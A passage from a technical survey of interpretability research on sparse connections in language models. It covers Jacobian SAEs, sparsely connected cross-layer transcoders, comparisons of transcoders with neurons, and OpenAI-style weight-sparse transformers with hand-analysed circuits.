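By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly one node in ten and one edge in 500. How much to prune is a judgement call. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, they scored how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounted for. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

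These graphs describe the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested them on the original model by suppressing features and measuring the effects. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The predictions were fairly good a layer or so downstream and much worse further downstream.

### Why others build sparsity in

Most of these searches start with a person choosing a task, so they find mechanisms only for behaviours that somebody thought to look for. The task also needs suitable prompts, including corrupted versions. These are easy to write for fill-in-the-blank sentences, but according to *Beyond Patching* (2026) they are substantially harder to construct for natural text and for behaviours with several steps. Marks and colleagues found thousands of circuits without choosing any tasks, by automatically grouping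 pieces of text that the model processes in similar ways, but they call evaluating those circuits an open problem. An attribution graph needs only a prompt, but it describes the model's computation on that prompt alone. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

The circuits can also be too big to read. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit with 0.03% of the edges still has more than a thousand. Using features as nodes makes the nodes clearer but far more numerous. With about a hundred active features per token, a 30-token prompt has about 3,000 feature nodes before pruning, and even the pruned graph is too big to take in at once.

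A search can delete edges but cannot change the units, which were never trained to have few connections. If the network spreads a computation over 2,000 edges between those units, the search must return either all 2,000 or a circuit that performs the computation less well. This is the main reason to train either the dictionary or the whole network to have sparse connections.

The best argument for circuit search is that it studies the model people actually use. A network trained to be sparse is a different network, and its circuits may not be the ones in the original model. Learned dictionaries, as Arora and colleagues point out, are only approximations, and they leave error terms that nobody can interpret. They also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 GPU-hours.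 Arora and colleagues trained nothing new. Their method, RelP, uses a simplified model to choose the neurons, but they tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

This reply is much stronger for circuits made of neurons than for the graphs of Marks and colleagues or Ameisen and colleagues, which themselves depend on trained dictionaries. It also doesn't remove the need to choose a task. Arora and colleagues got their method to work without matched pairs of prompts, but they still needed to know that the relevant contrast was singular versus plural. Their figure of 200 counts neurons, which can have up to 19,900 connections among them, and the agreement result does not by itself establish how many of those connections the model needs.

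## Training feature dictionaries for sparse Jacobians

A researcher can look for new units that have few connections between them on ordinary text, instead of searching for circuits among existing units.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They looked for a better set of axes for each layer's activations, assuming that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If that is true, researchers can calculate the features by rotating and rescaling the activation space, without training a dictionary.

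The calculation starts with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest so that they all vary equally. It then works backwards from the last layer. At each layer, it collects the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current directions, over many inputs, and stacks them into one large matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the new axes. Directions with no effect on the next layer drop out, even if activations vary a lot along them.

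For a single matrix, a singular value decomposition finds input and output axes such that each input axis affects only one output axis, and no graph of that matrix could be sparser. But a network's matrix of derivatives changes with its input, and the method of Bushnaq and colleagues chooses the next layer's axes before the current layer's. They describe their choice of axes as a guess and have not proven that it always gives the sparsest interactions.

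They compared the new axes with plain PCA by deleting the weakest connections until performance began to drop. In a small image classifier with ten classes, the new axes needed fewer connections in every layer and in all five training runs, and in one run 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. One direction in each layer was almost solely responsible for telling animals from vehicles. When they set it to its average value for the image's true category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Results were less clear on a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The new axes needed fewer connections across the attention layer in every run, but across the MLP layer in only three runs out of five.

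The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 Small, deleting 80% to 95% of the connections between successive layers raised the loss by less than 0.1, but the same was true with PCA, and the new axes did only slightly better. Two sets of 768 directions have about 590,000 possible connections between them, so keeping even 5% would leave about 29,000. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others that Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning. The gains over PCA were more consistent in a much smaller language model, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that similar gains in GPT-2 Small would still have been too small to be useful. They suspect that their starting assumption was wrong. If a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

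### A penalty on the derivatives

Farnik and colleagues drop that assumption. A *Jacobian SAE*, or JSAE, is a pair of k-sparse SAEs that they train together, one on an MLP's input x and the other on its output y. To describe what the MLP does to features, they define a function from the strengths of the input features, s_x, to the strengths of the output features, s_y:

s_y = f_s(s_x) = e_y(f(d_x(τ(s_x))))

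Reading from the inside out, τ keeps the k largest entries, d_x decodes them into an activation vector, f is the MLP, and e_y encodes the result with the output SAE. Each entry Jᵢⱼ of this function's Jacobian is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. The training loss is

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where MSE is the mean squared error and λ is the strength of the penalty. At most k² entries of J can be nonzero, so the last term is λ times their average size. Setting λ to 0 gives two ordinary SAEs.

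The loss for sparse Jacobians depends on the features at both ends of every connection, unlike the losses of separately trained SAEs, so training can favor some dictionaries over others that reconstruct equally well.

For example, suppose a layer maps input feature 1 to the direction u₁ and input feature 2 to u₂, at right angles to u₁. If the output features also lie along u₁ and u₂, the Jacobian has two entries of 1 and two of 0, and the absolute values add up to 2. If the output features lie along (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, all four entries have size 0.71 and add up to 2.83. With k = 2, both dictionaries can reconstruct the output exactly (provided feature 1 is always the stronger, so that no strength goes negative), but the penalty is lower for the first, which has only two connections. A penalty on the squared entries would be 2 for both, so it would favour neither.

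The first version of the training was unstable. It passed the input SAE's reconstruction through the MLP and trained the output SAE on the result, so the output SAE's training data changed whenever the input SAE did. Early in training, before the input SAE had learned anything, the output SAE had no meaningful data to learn from. The final version passes the real activations through the MLP instead, so both SAEs learn from activations that occur in the unmodified network.

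### Making the Jacobian affordable

Computing J directly at every training step would be impractical. Farnik and colleagues give the example of a model with 1,000 dimensions, dictionaries 32 times as wide, and a batch of 1,000 tokens. The Jacobians would then have 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a trillion.

With k = 32, computing the 32 × 32 block for the active pairs on each token is enough, which comes to about a million entries for the whole batch. The τ in the definition of f_s makes this exact, and it doesn't change s_x, which already has only k nonzero entries.

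Standard software for computing derivatives would still need k backward passes to fill in the block. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula by hand instead:

J_active = (E_y W₂) · S · (W₁ D_x)

Here D_x holds the decoder directions of the k active input features, and E_y holds the encoder directions of the k active output features. As before, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, and the diagonal matrix S holds its slopes. If the MLP has m neurons, the left bracket is k × m and the right bracket is m × k. The calculation takes only three matrix multiplications, because multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales rows or columns.

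Training a JSAE pair on Pythia-70M with 100 million tokens and a single consumer graphics card took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds about 9% to the training time.

### How sparse the connections become

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, usually setting k = 32. They measured the share of entries in the active block above various cutoffs, averaged over 10 million tokens. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the JSAE had far fewer large entries than ordinary SAEs, and the pattern was the same in the smaller models.

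The remaining entries vary widely in size. In the JSAE for that layer, the median pair of features had an average derivative of about 0.0007, while some of the strongest pairs reached 0.4. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the median was about 0.009. The paper's main measure of sparsity is the share of entries above 0.01. That threshold is about fifteen times the median in the first model but barely above the median in Pythia-70M, so the share is not comparable between models.

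To check whether the entries were all shrinking together, they treated the Jacobian as one long vector and computed several of its *Lp norms*, (Σ|Jᵢⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Norms with low p depend on all the entries, while norms with high p depend almost entirely on the largest ones. Suppose the entries are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Halving them all halves every norm. Reducing only the small ones to 0.1 lowers the L1 norm from 6 to 3.3 but leaves the largest entry at 3. In layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the penalty mainly lowered the norms with low p, which is consistent with removing weak connections. The Jacobian also shrank slightly.

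Making the Jacobian sparser worsens reconstruction. With a small λ, the JSAE performs about as well as ordinary SAEs. With a large λ, it reconstructs activations poorly, and inserting its reconstructions into the model harms the predictions more. Farnik and colleagues found intermediate values of λ that make the Jacobian much sparser and the loss only slightly worse. The best value was about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and about 1 for Pythia-70M. Almost all of the damage occurs in the output SAE, and they leave the reason to future work. At a fixed λ, reconstruction was also worse in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, and they suspect that each layer needs its own λ.

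JSAE features seem to be about as interpretable as ordinary SAE features, and scored very close to them in the layers tested. To score a feature, one language model reads texts that activate it and writes an explanation, and another judges whether the highlighted words in new texts would activate a feature with that explanation. However, these scores are weak evidence about computation, because Heap and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary SAEs scored about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones.

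Farnik and colleagues also looked at some of the strongest connections. In three of them, the input and output features both activate on the same thing: just before the "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't", on "non-", or on text about food service. In another, the input feature is active weakly on "there" and strongly on a following "may" or "would", and the output feature is active on both. They published five such pairs, and in four of them the two features respond to the same thing. These connections are easy to read, but they suggest that the MLP is strengthening or passing on a feature, so they show little about how it computes a new feature from several others. Farnik and colleagues call interpreting such pairs very subtle and leave it to future work.

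### The control with random weights

To test whether the sparse connections resulted from training or would appear in any network, Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on copies of the Pythia models with randomly reset weights. The trained models had substantially sparser Jacobians with JSAEs, and sparser ones with ordinary SAEs too, though that gap was fairly small. The penalty also made more difference in the trained models.

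This difference between trained and random networks is the best evidence that the sparse connections reflect something the network learned. It is stronger evidence than the interpretability scores, which, given Heap and colleagues' result, might not have distinguished the two kinds of network at all. But the comparison uses fixed cutoffs, so the earlier objection about scale still applies: resetting the weights can change the size of an MLP's outputs as well as the structure of its computation. The norm check does not settle this, because it compares dictionaries with different values of λ, not trained and random networks. Repeating it on those networks would be a natural next step. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

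### How far the derivatives can be trusted

Farnik and colleagues also checked how output features respond to large changes. They varied one input feature between 0 and at least 5, held the other input features fixed, and recorded one output feature. In a sample of 10,000 pairs of input and output features, 88% of the responses were straight lines. Another 10% stayed at zero up to some point and then jumped to a straight line, and the remaining 2% had other shapes. Where the response is a straight line, the derivative at any point gives the effect of a change of any size.

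Subtracting 1 from an input feature had almost the same result in Pythia-410M as in the smaller model described earlier. Across 10 million pairs in layer 15, the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output feature 97.7% of the time. JSAEs also had noticeably more straight-line responses than ordinary SAEs. Straight-line responses are probably common partly because each input feature is one of 32 contributions to a neuron's input, so changing it rarely moves the neuron far along its activation curve. The test is reassuring only for changes to one feature at a time, because it leaves out effects that depend on two features together.

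### An independent test

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested JSAEs on a transformer with four layers and 216,000 parameters that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. Each dictionary had 512 features, so there were 262,144 possible connections across each MLP. They ranked these connections by integrated gradients, removed all but the top n, and measured how far the predictions moved from the intact model's. The score is the area under the curve of this difference plotted against n. A lower score means the model needs fewer connections.

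Fillingham and colleagues tried twelve penalty strengths and used the best one for each layer. JSAEs scored 24.5% better than ordinary k-sparse SAEs in the second layer and 9.6% better in the third. They scored 14% worse in the fourth layer and about seven times worse in the first, although the scores in the first layer were tiny. The researchers report an overall improvement of 8.5%, but the scores they list for the four layers add up to an improvement of only about 1%.

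The score depends on both the number of connections and the quality of reconstruction, because it always compares against the intact model. A second version compares against the model with both SAEs inserted, which leaves out most of the effect of reconstruction errors. In the third layer, the strongest penalty lowered this second score by about 90% but raised the main score to more than 2.5 times its original value. The penalty made the connections sparser and the reconstructions worse. In the fourth layer, no strength of penalty improved either score, so some layers may not have a sparser description that this method can find.

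These results are less favourable than those of Farnik and colleagues, but the model is tiny and the score is not ideal for this purpose. The score is an area that covers every value of n up to 262,144, so graphs small enough for a person to read hardly affect it. A method could make the top 200 connections much more informative and barely improve its score.

### Beyond a single MLP

Farnik and colleagues' method covers one MLP layer at a time and doesn't include attention. Their formula applies only to the kind of MLP in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent language models use *gated* MLPs, which take two linear readings of the stream, pass one through an activation function and multiply the two together. Farnik and colleagues expect extending the method to gated MLPs to be fairly easy. By the product rule, the Jacobian would have two terms of the same form as before, so the amount of computation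 should stay manageable. It is less clear whether derivatives would be as reliable, because an input feature would usually affect both readings, and the product of two linear functions is curved.

The formula is easier to extend to the *skip connection*, the path by which the stream carries its old contents past the MLP. Fillingham and colleagues give the Jacobian for the whole MLP block as

J_active = E_y (I + W₂SW₁H) D_x

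where I is the identity matrix, for the skip connection, and H holds the slopes of the normalisation step before the MLP. The usual normalisation step makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate, so H would not be diagonal and the calculation would be too expensive. They replaced it with a function that acts on each coordinate separately and trained the model further to adjust. Their published scores for JSAEs cover only the MLP without the skip connection.

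Attention is harder because it moves information between tokens. For GPT-2 Small reading 1,024 tokens, the full table of derivatives across an attention layer would have about 600 billion entries and take more than 2 terabytes to store. Keeping only 32 active features per token would reduce the table to about 540 million entries, still about 500 times as many as for an MLP on the same text. Fillingham and colleagues could not train JSAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks.

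*Staircase SAEs* are a proposed alternative to training with a Jacobian penalty. Each layer's dictionary contains all the features from earlier layers plus a new set. A feature that passes through several layers unchanged can then keep the same dictionary entry throughout, which should remove the spurious connections that appear when separately trained dictionaries split it up differently. This method works anywhere in the residual stream.

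Across whole transformer blocks, staircase SAEs scored 29% worse than ordinary k-sparse SAEs. When Fillingham and colleagues divided each score by the number of possible connections, which they argue is fairer to larger dictionaries, staircase SAEs came out 63% better. But in the last block, the staircase dictionaries have 20 times as many possible connections as the ordinary ones, so the division lowers their score 20 times as much. Their undivided score there was more than twice as high (worse), so the apparent advantage comes entirely from the division. Someone trying to read the graph cares about how many connections the model needs, and by that measure staircase SAEs helped only in the first block.

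## Transcoders whose features have few inputs

A Jacobian penalty weakens connections but doesn't remove them. Other researchers have tried to learn which connections to keep and set the rest to exactly zero.

### Fitting sparse maps between existing features

In an early forum post, a researcher kept a set of SAEs for Pythia-70M fixed and learned only the connections between them. In each of five layers, the researcher took the strengths of the features before the MLP, F₁, and after it, F₂, and fitted a linear map:

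F₂ ≈ W F₁

The researcher then fitted a small network with a ReLU to the same data and compared the two errors for each feature. A feature counted as almost linear if the ReLU network reduced the error by less than 0.001, after scaling for the size of each layer's activations. This was true of 78% of features in layer 1 and between 96% and 99% in layers 2 to 5. The cutoff was fairly arbitrary, and a small difference in error doesn't mean that either fit was good. Many of the worst exceptions activate very strongly on the first few tokens of a text.

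With a penalty on the weights in W, some features had very short formulas. For example, one output feature was about

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

where each word stands for an input feature that activates on it. Another took a feature for "said" and subtracted 0.21 times a feature for "said" after a quotation, so it activates on "said" only where there was no quotation before it.

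These formulas are easy to read, but they describe correlations. If two input features always occur together and the MLP uses only the first, the map could put all its weight on the second and predict the output equally well.

### Features that write to every later layer

With transcoders, researchers can calculate connections instead of estimating them. The direct connection between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, and is often called a *virtual weight*. Dunefsky, lead author on the transcoder paper discussed earlier, wrote in a forum comment that an attempt to train a transcoder with a penalty on its connections to SAE features "didn't quite work out".

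Transcoders for single layers also produce long chains. Models often strengthen the same feature over many layers, and each layer's transcoder needs its own copy of it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Their *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) avoids this by letting each feature read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For example, its features at layer 3 are

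a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

and its reconstruction of the MLP output at layer 3 is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the stream before the MLP, E₃ is the encoder, and D₁₃ holds the directions that layer-1 features write to layer 3. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

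where a is a feature's strength, ‖d‖ is the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features and doesn't press much harder on strong ones.

The cross-layer version replaced the chain of Copenhagen features with features at layer 1. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders. However, one feature may represent computation that the original model spreads over several layers, and *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training rewards this kind of mismatch.

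The weights of a CLT don't change with the input, so in principle they give a single graph that holds for all text. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the weights this way to study image models. However, interference makes this graph hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

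They got a much more readable list by multiplying each virtual weight by the average strength of the source feature, weighted by how active the target was:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and the target, and E is an average over text. This removes connections between features that never occur together. Unfortunately, it also removes any connection through which one feature reliably switches another off, because those two features never occur together either.

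### Learning which connections to keep

Jacob Drori's forum post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a way to learn the list of connections during training. Drori trained a CLT on Pythia-70M, together with an SAE on the attention output at each layer. Each dictionary had 4,096 latents, with 16 active per token.

The method gives every virtual weight V a mask M, which is either 0 or 1. The strengths f of the latents in a dictionary are then

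f = σ(Σ (M × V) f_up)

where the sum runs over all the earlier dictionaries, f_up holds the strengths of their latents, and σ keeps the 16 largest values. If a latent has virtual weights of 0.9, 0.03 and −0.4 from three earlier latents, and the masks are 1, 0 and 1, it receives nothing from the second latent on any input. The connection with weight −0.4 can stay, so the method can represent one latent suppressing another.

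Applying this formula layer by layer gives a *sparse pass* that is nearly a standalone model. It still takes the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model, and every latent can read the initial token vectors without restriction. For connections that go through attention, the virtual weights also include how each attention head transforms the information it copies.

Training has to choose the masks, but a value that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative. Drori therefore stores a soft value between 0 and 1 for each connection. The sparse pass rounds it, so 0.6 becomes 1 and 0.4 becomes 0, while the training algorithm adjusts the soft value as if it had not been rounded. A penalty pushes the soft values down, so a connection survives only if removing it would raise the rest of the loss enough.

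The loss has four terms:

1. The reconstruction error of the dictionaries when they read the original model's activations in the usual way.
2. The reconstruction error of the sparse pass.
3. A faithfulness term that ties the sparse pass to the ordinary one.
4. The penalty on the masks.

The second and fourth terms alone would produce an accurate model with few connections, but that model might work quite differently from the original. The ordinary pass reads the original activations at every layer, so it is less able to depart from them, and the faithfulness term keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one. The first term also makes training more stable. Early on, the sparse pass feeds each layer's mistakes into the next, so without the first term the later layers would have little to learn from.

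Drori varied the strength of the mask penalty and plotted reconstruction error against the median number of connections per live latent (one that activates at least once in about a million tokens). Error fell as the number of connections rose, then levelled off. It stayed above the error of ordinary dictionaries even with every connection allowed, because the sparse pass leaves out the dictionaries' errors and the resulting mistakes build up from layer to layer.

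Drori then looked at latents from a run with a median of about 100 connections. Many of the strongest connections made sense:

- A latent for biographies, especially the parts about education, takes input from similar latents, which in turn take input from latents for words like "university" and "faculty".
- A latent for news about companies and countries takes input from latents for "business", names of countries and names of news outlets.

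Others did not. A latent that activates after words like "digital" and "visual" connected strongly to a latent for tokens that follow the letter "y".

### What still goes wrong

The first of the four problems Drori lists, that many latents never activate, seems mostly fixable. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, using an extra loss term of the kind Drori suggests. Only about 3% of the latents in their k-sparse versions were dead, compared with 41% in a JumpReLU version. But even with no limit on connections, their best CLT left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained with 360 active latents per token. The extra error of the sparse pass, Drori's second problem, would add to this.

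The third problem is memory. The masks between two dictionaries of 4,096 latents each have about 17 million entries, and with 32,000 latents each they would have about a billion. The number of pairs of dictionaries also grows with the square of the number of layers. Drori suggests training normally for a period, picking perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each latent based on which latents occur together, and storing masks only for those.

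The last problem, *feature splitting*, may be harder to solve. One latent in Drori's run, which activates on capitalised words after "of", has 169 incoming connections, most of them apparently from latents that each detect "of" in a different context. A single "of" latent would have been enough, but the dictionary didn't contain one. Adding broad latents alongside the specific ones isn't a simple fix. If an "animal" latent and an "elephant" latent are both active, and the elephant direction already includes what elephants share with other animals, their sum counts that part twice (Drori credits this argument to Lucius Bushnaq). Grouping similar latents by hand makes the graph easier to read, but the masks would still have to keep all 169 connections.

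### An exact graph of a substitute

Connections are easier to count in Drori's method than in a Jacobian SAE. The mask makes a cutoff unnecessary and prevents many weak connections from adding up to a large hidden effect. The set of connections is also the same on every input, and the method covers every layer instead of one MLP.

The drawback is that the exact zeros exist only in the replacement model. The faithfulness term compares activations, and two different mechanisms can produce the same activations. A Jacobian SAE keeps the real MLP between its two dictionaries, so its derivatives are less cleanly sparse but describe the original layer more directly. Requiring each latent to have a fixed list of inputs is also stricter than Jacobian sparsity. A latent that uses ten inputs at a time, but different ones in different contexts, might need hundreds of connections.

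Drori aims to reconstruct a model's activations accurately with very few connections per latent, and to explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier methods do with a circuit of the same size. Drori expects obvious gains in interpretability only below about 20 connections per latent, and the median of 100 is far above that. As Fillingham and colleagues point out, a plain count of connections also favours small dictionaries with dense connections. Many of Drori's latents are dead, which leaves each live one with fewer possible inputs and can make the count look more favourable.

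Drori also skipped an important comparison: training ordinary dictionaries and keeping only their largest virtual weights. Drori doubts the sparse version would give much more insight than that, and says the results are little evidence about whether the approach will work.

### Whether the learned units are neurons

All of this assumes that learned features are better units than the network's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested that assumption on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

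In these models' gated MLPs, call a neuron's two readings of the stream g (the one that goes through the activation function) and u. When g is large, the neuron's activation is roughly g × u, and its derivative is

u · w_gate + g · w_up

where w_gate and w_up are the directions of the two readings. If u and g are about equal, the derivative points along w_up + w_gate. If u is about −g, it points along w_up − w_gate. Each neuron therefore behaves like two features with different encoder directions and opposite decoder directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

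Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of the transcoder's dictionary but 63.8% of its activations. In the 27B model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

Neuron features also seem to be the part of a transcoder that best matches the MLP. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was the same using only the neuron features, and about 0.05 using only the other features.

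Shabalin and Piotrowski next trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million, only 22,000 reappeared. They note that 22,000 is close to the number of neuron directions in the layer, 20,480, but only 10,500 of the reappearing features were neuron features. The other reappearing features may be real units that training finds reliably but no single neuron represents.

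They also compared transcoders with sparsified MLPs, which keep only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. Sparsified MLPs did badly on their own, as Ameisen and colleagues had found with a similar baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a trained linear correction to the output, which kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although reconstruction was still much worse. This comparison somewhat favours the sparsified MLPs, because the correction was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence used to measure the predictions, and transcoders usually are not.

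Transcoders find some things that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right pair in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings are active. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into features that respond only to red.

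Neurons may already have fairly sparse connections too. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, ranked the possible inputs to each neuron by a score that needs no training:

score = (dot product)² × variance of the input's activation

The dot product is between the direction the input writes and the direction the neuron reads. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, keeping a small subset of top inputs and setting the others to their averages preserved most neurons' activations. Doing this in every layer at once left the models' predictions largely intact, but only at moderate sparsity.

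So in late layers, a researcher should probably start from neurons and use a learned dictionary only if it beats them. The case for new units is stronger in early layers, and for concepts that the network spreads over several neurons. But none of the 13 transcoders had a penalty on connections, so such a penalty might still produce more stable features. To test this, someone could train Drori's model twice from different random starts and check whether the same latents appear with the same connections, then apply the same limit on connections to neurons. If the two runs disagree, the graph described by the masks depends on the random start, however few connections it has.

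## Networks with most weights set to zero

Jacobian SAEs and sparsely connected transcoders start from an already trained network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead train a new language model in which almost every weight is exactly zero.

One argument for training networks with most weights set to zero starts from the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections, which superposition squeezes into too few dimensions. If that is right, a wide network with few connections should be closer to the untangled version. Having few connections also discourages the model from spreading a concept out. A neuron in a dense network has a weight for every dimension of the residual stream, so it can read a concept spread over 500 of them without needing more weights. A neuron with ten nonzero input weights can read at most ten dimensions, so training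 favors keeping each concept in one or two places.

### Training with few connections

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call *channels*. The training text is Python code generated by earlier OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens of this code are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python.

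In each training step, the optimiser first updates all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero. The algorithm then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, including the one that turns tokens into vectors.

For example, suppose a matrix may keep three weights, currently 0.9, −0.4 and 0.03. An update lowers the third to 0.02 and raises one of the zeros to 0.04. The algorithm keeps the 0.04 and sets the 0.02 to zero, so one connection replaces another. Because the algorithm resets zeroed weights after every step, a new connection can form only if a single update makes its weight larger in magnitude than the smallest kept weight. This is hard once the kept weights are large.

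Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and steadily lower the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. They also raise the learning rate as weights disappear, and without this the gradual schedule brought no benefit. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end of training. A separate rule leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that it doesn't stop working.

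The activations are sparse too, though much less so. At every node, the model keeps only the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes, whereas an SAE might keep 32 out of 32,000. Some activation sparsity made the circuits smaller for a given loss, but too much made the trade-off between circuit size and loss worse.

One part of the model is dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table adds to the score of each possible next token based on the current one. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens commonly follow which. Gao and colleagues accept this exception because the table is easy to understand.

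### Measuring the size of a circuit

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow the variable's name. In others, the choice is whether a line needs a colon, or whether a file should be opened for reading or writing.

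For each task they look for the smallest circuit that still performs it. Each node gets a trainable number and stays in the circuit if that number is positive. The algorithm mean-ablates the other nodes. Training adjusts these numbers to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty on the number of nodes, while the model's weights stay fixed. A final search picks the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15, roughly the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 86%.

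The same nodes have to work for every prompt and every token position, so the result, unlike an attribution graph, is one circuit for the whole task. Circuit size is the number of edges, and a model's score is the geometric mean of circuit size over the 20 tasks.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicts Python about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges. Removing these circuits severely damaged performance, so they passed the necessity test. Part of the gap in edges arises because nearly every pair of nodes joined by a matrix in a dense model has an edge, so a dense circuit would have more edges even with the same number of nodes. Those extra edges still make the dense circuit harder to read.

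These results rely on mean ablation. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main findings but argues that the pruned circuits do not reflect what the model computes. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small models with the same rule for zeroing weights and found that exact claims about a circuit could change with the pruning threshold even when coarser summaries stayed the same.

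Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. A wider model has more places to put each nonzero weight. Recording the positions of K nonzero weights among N possible ones takes about K log₂ N bits, so doubling N adds roughly one bit of choice per nonzero weight. Widening also leaves each neuron and channel with fewer connections.

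Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits this simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the model's predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### Circuits small enough to draw

Edge counts don't measure whether a person can understand a circuit, so Gao and colleagues also worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple.

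The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token's query is about the same on every input, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

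Suppose the detector is 1 on any opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the type is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. If the head puts nearly all its attention on the opening mark, its output is about 1 or −1. A positive output raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises the score of the single one. The words inside the string have no effect, because their keys are 0.

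Gao and colleagues tested the claim about the query by fixing it at a constant value on all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so the query is nearly constant. They also found that, across the training text, one of the circuit's nodes was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked a good example and that other nodes are less clean.

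The two neurons, the key and the value together have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The total matters because a researcher who didn't know about the task could only start from a component and follow its edges. That seems possible with 41 edges, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic about it.

The circuit that counts brackets is much harder to isolate. It ends a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel's values over all the tokens so far. Another head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. The simplified drawing of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. But the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components that Gao and colleagues left out of the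 description have another 1,217.

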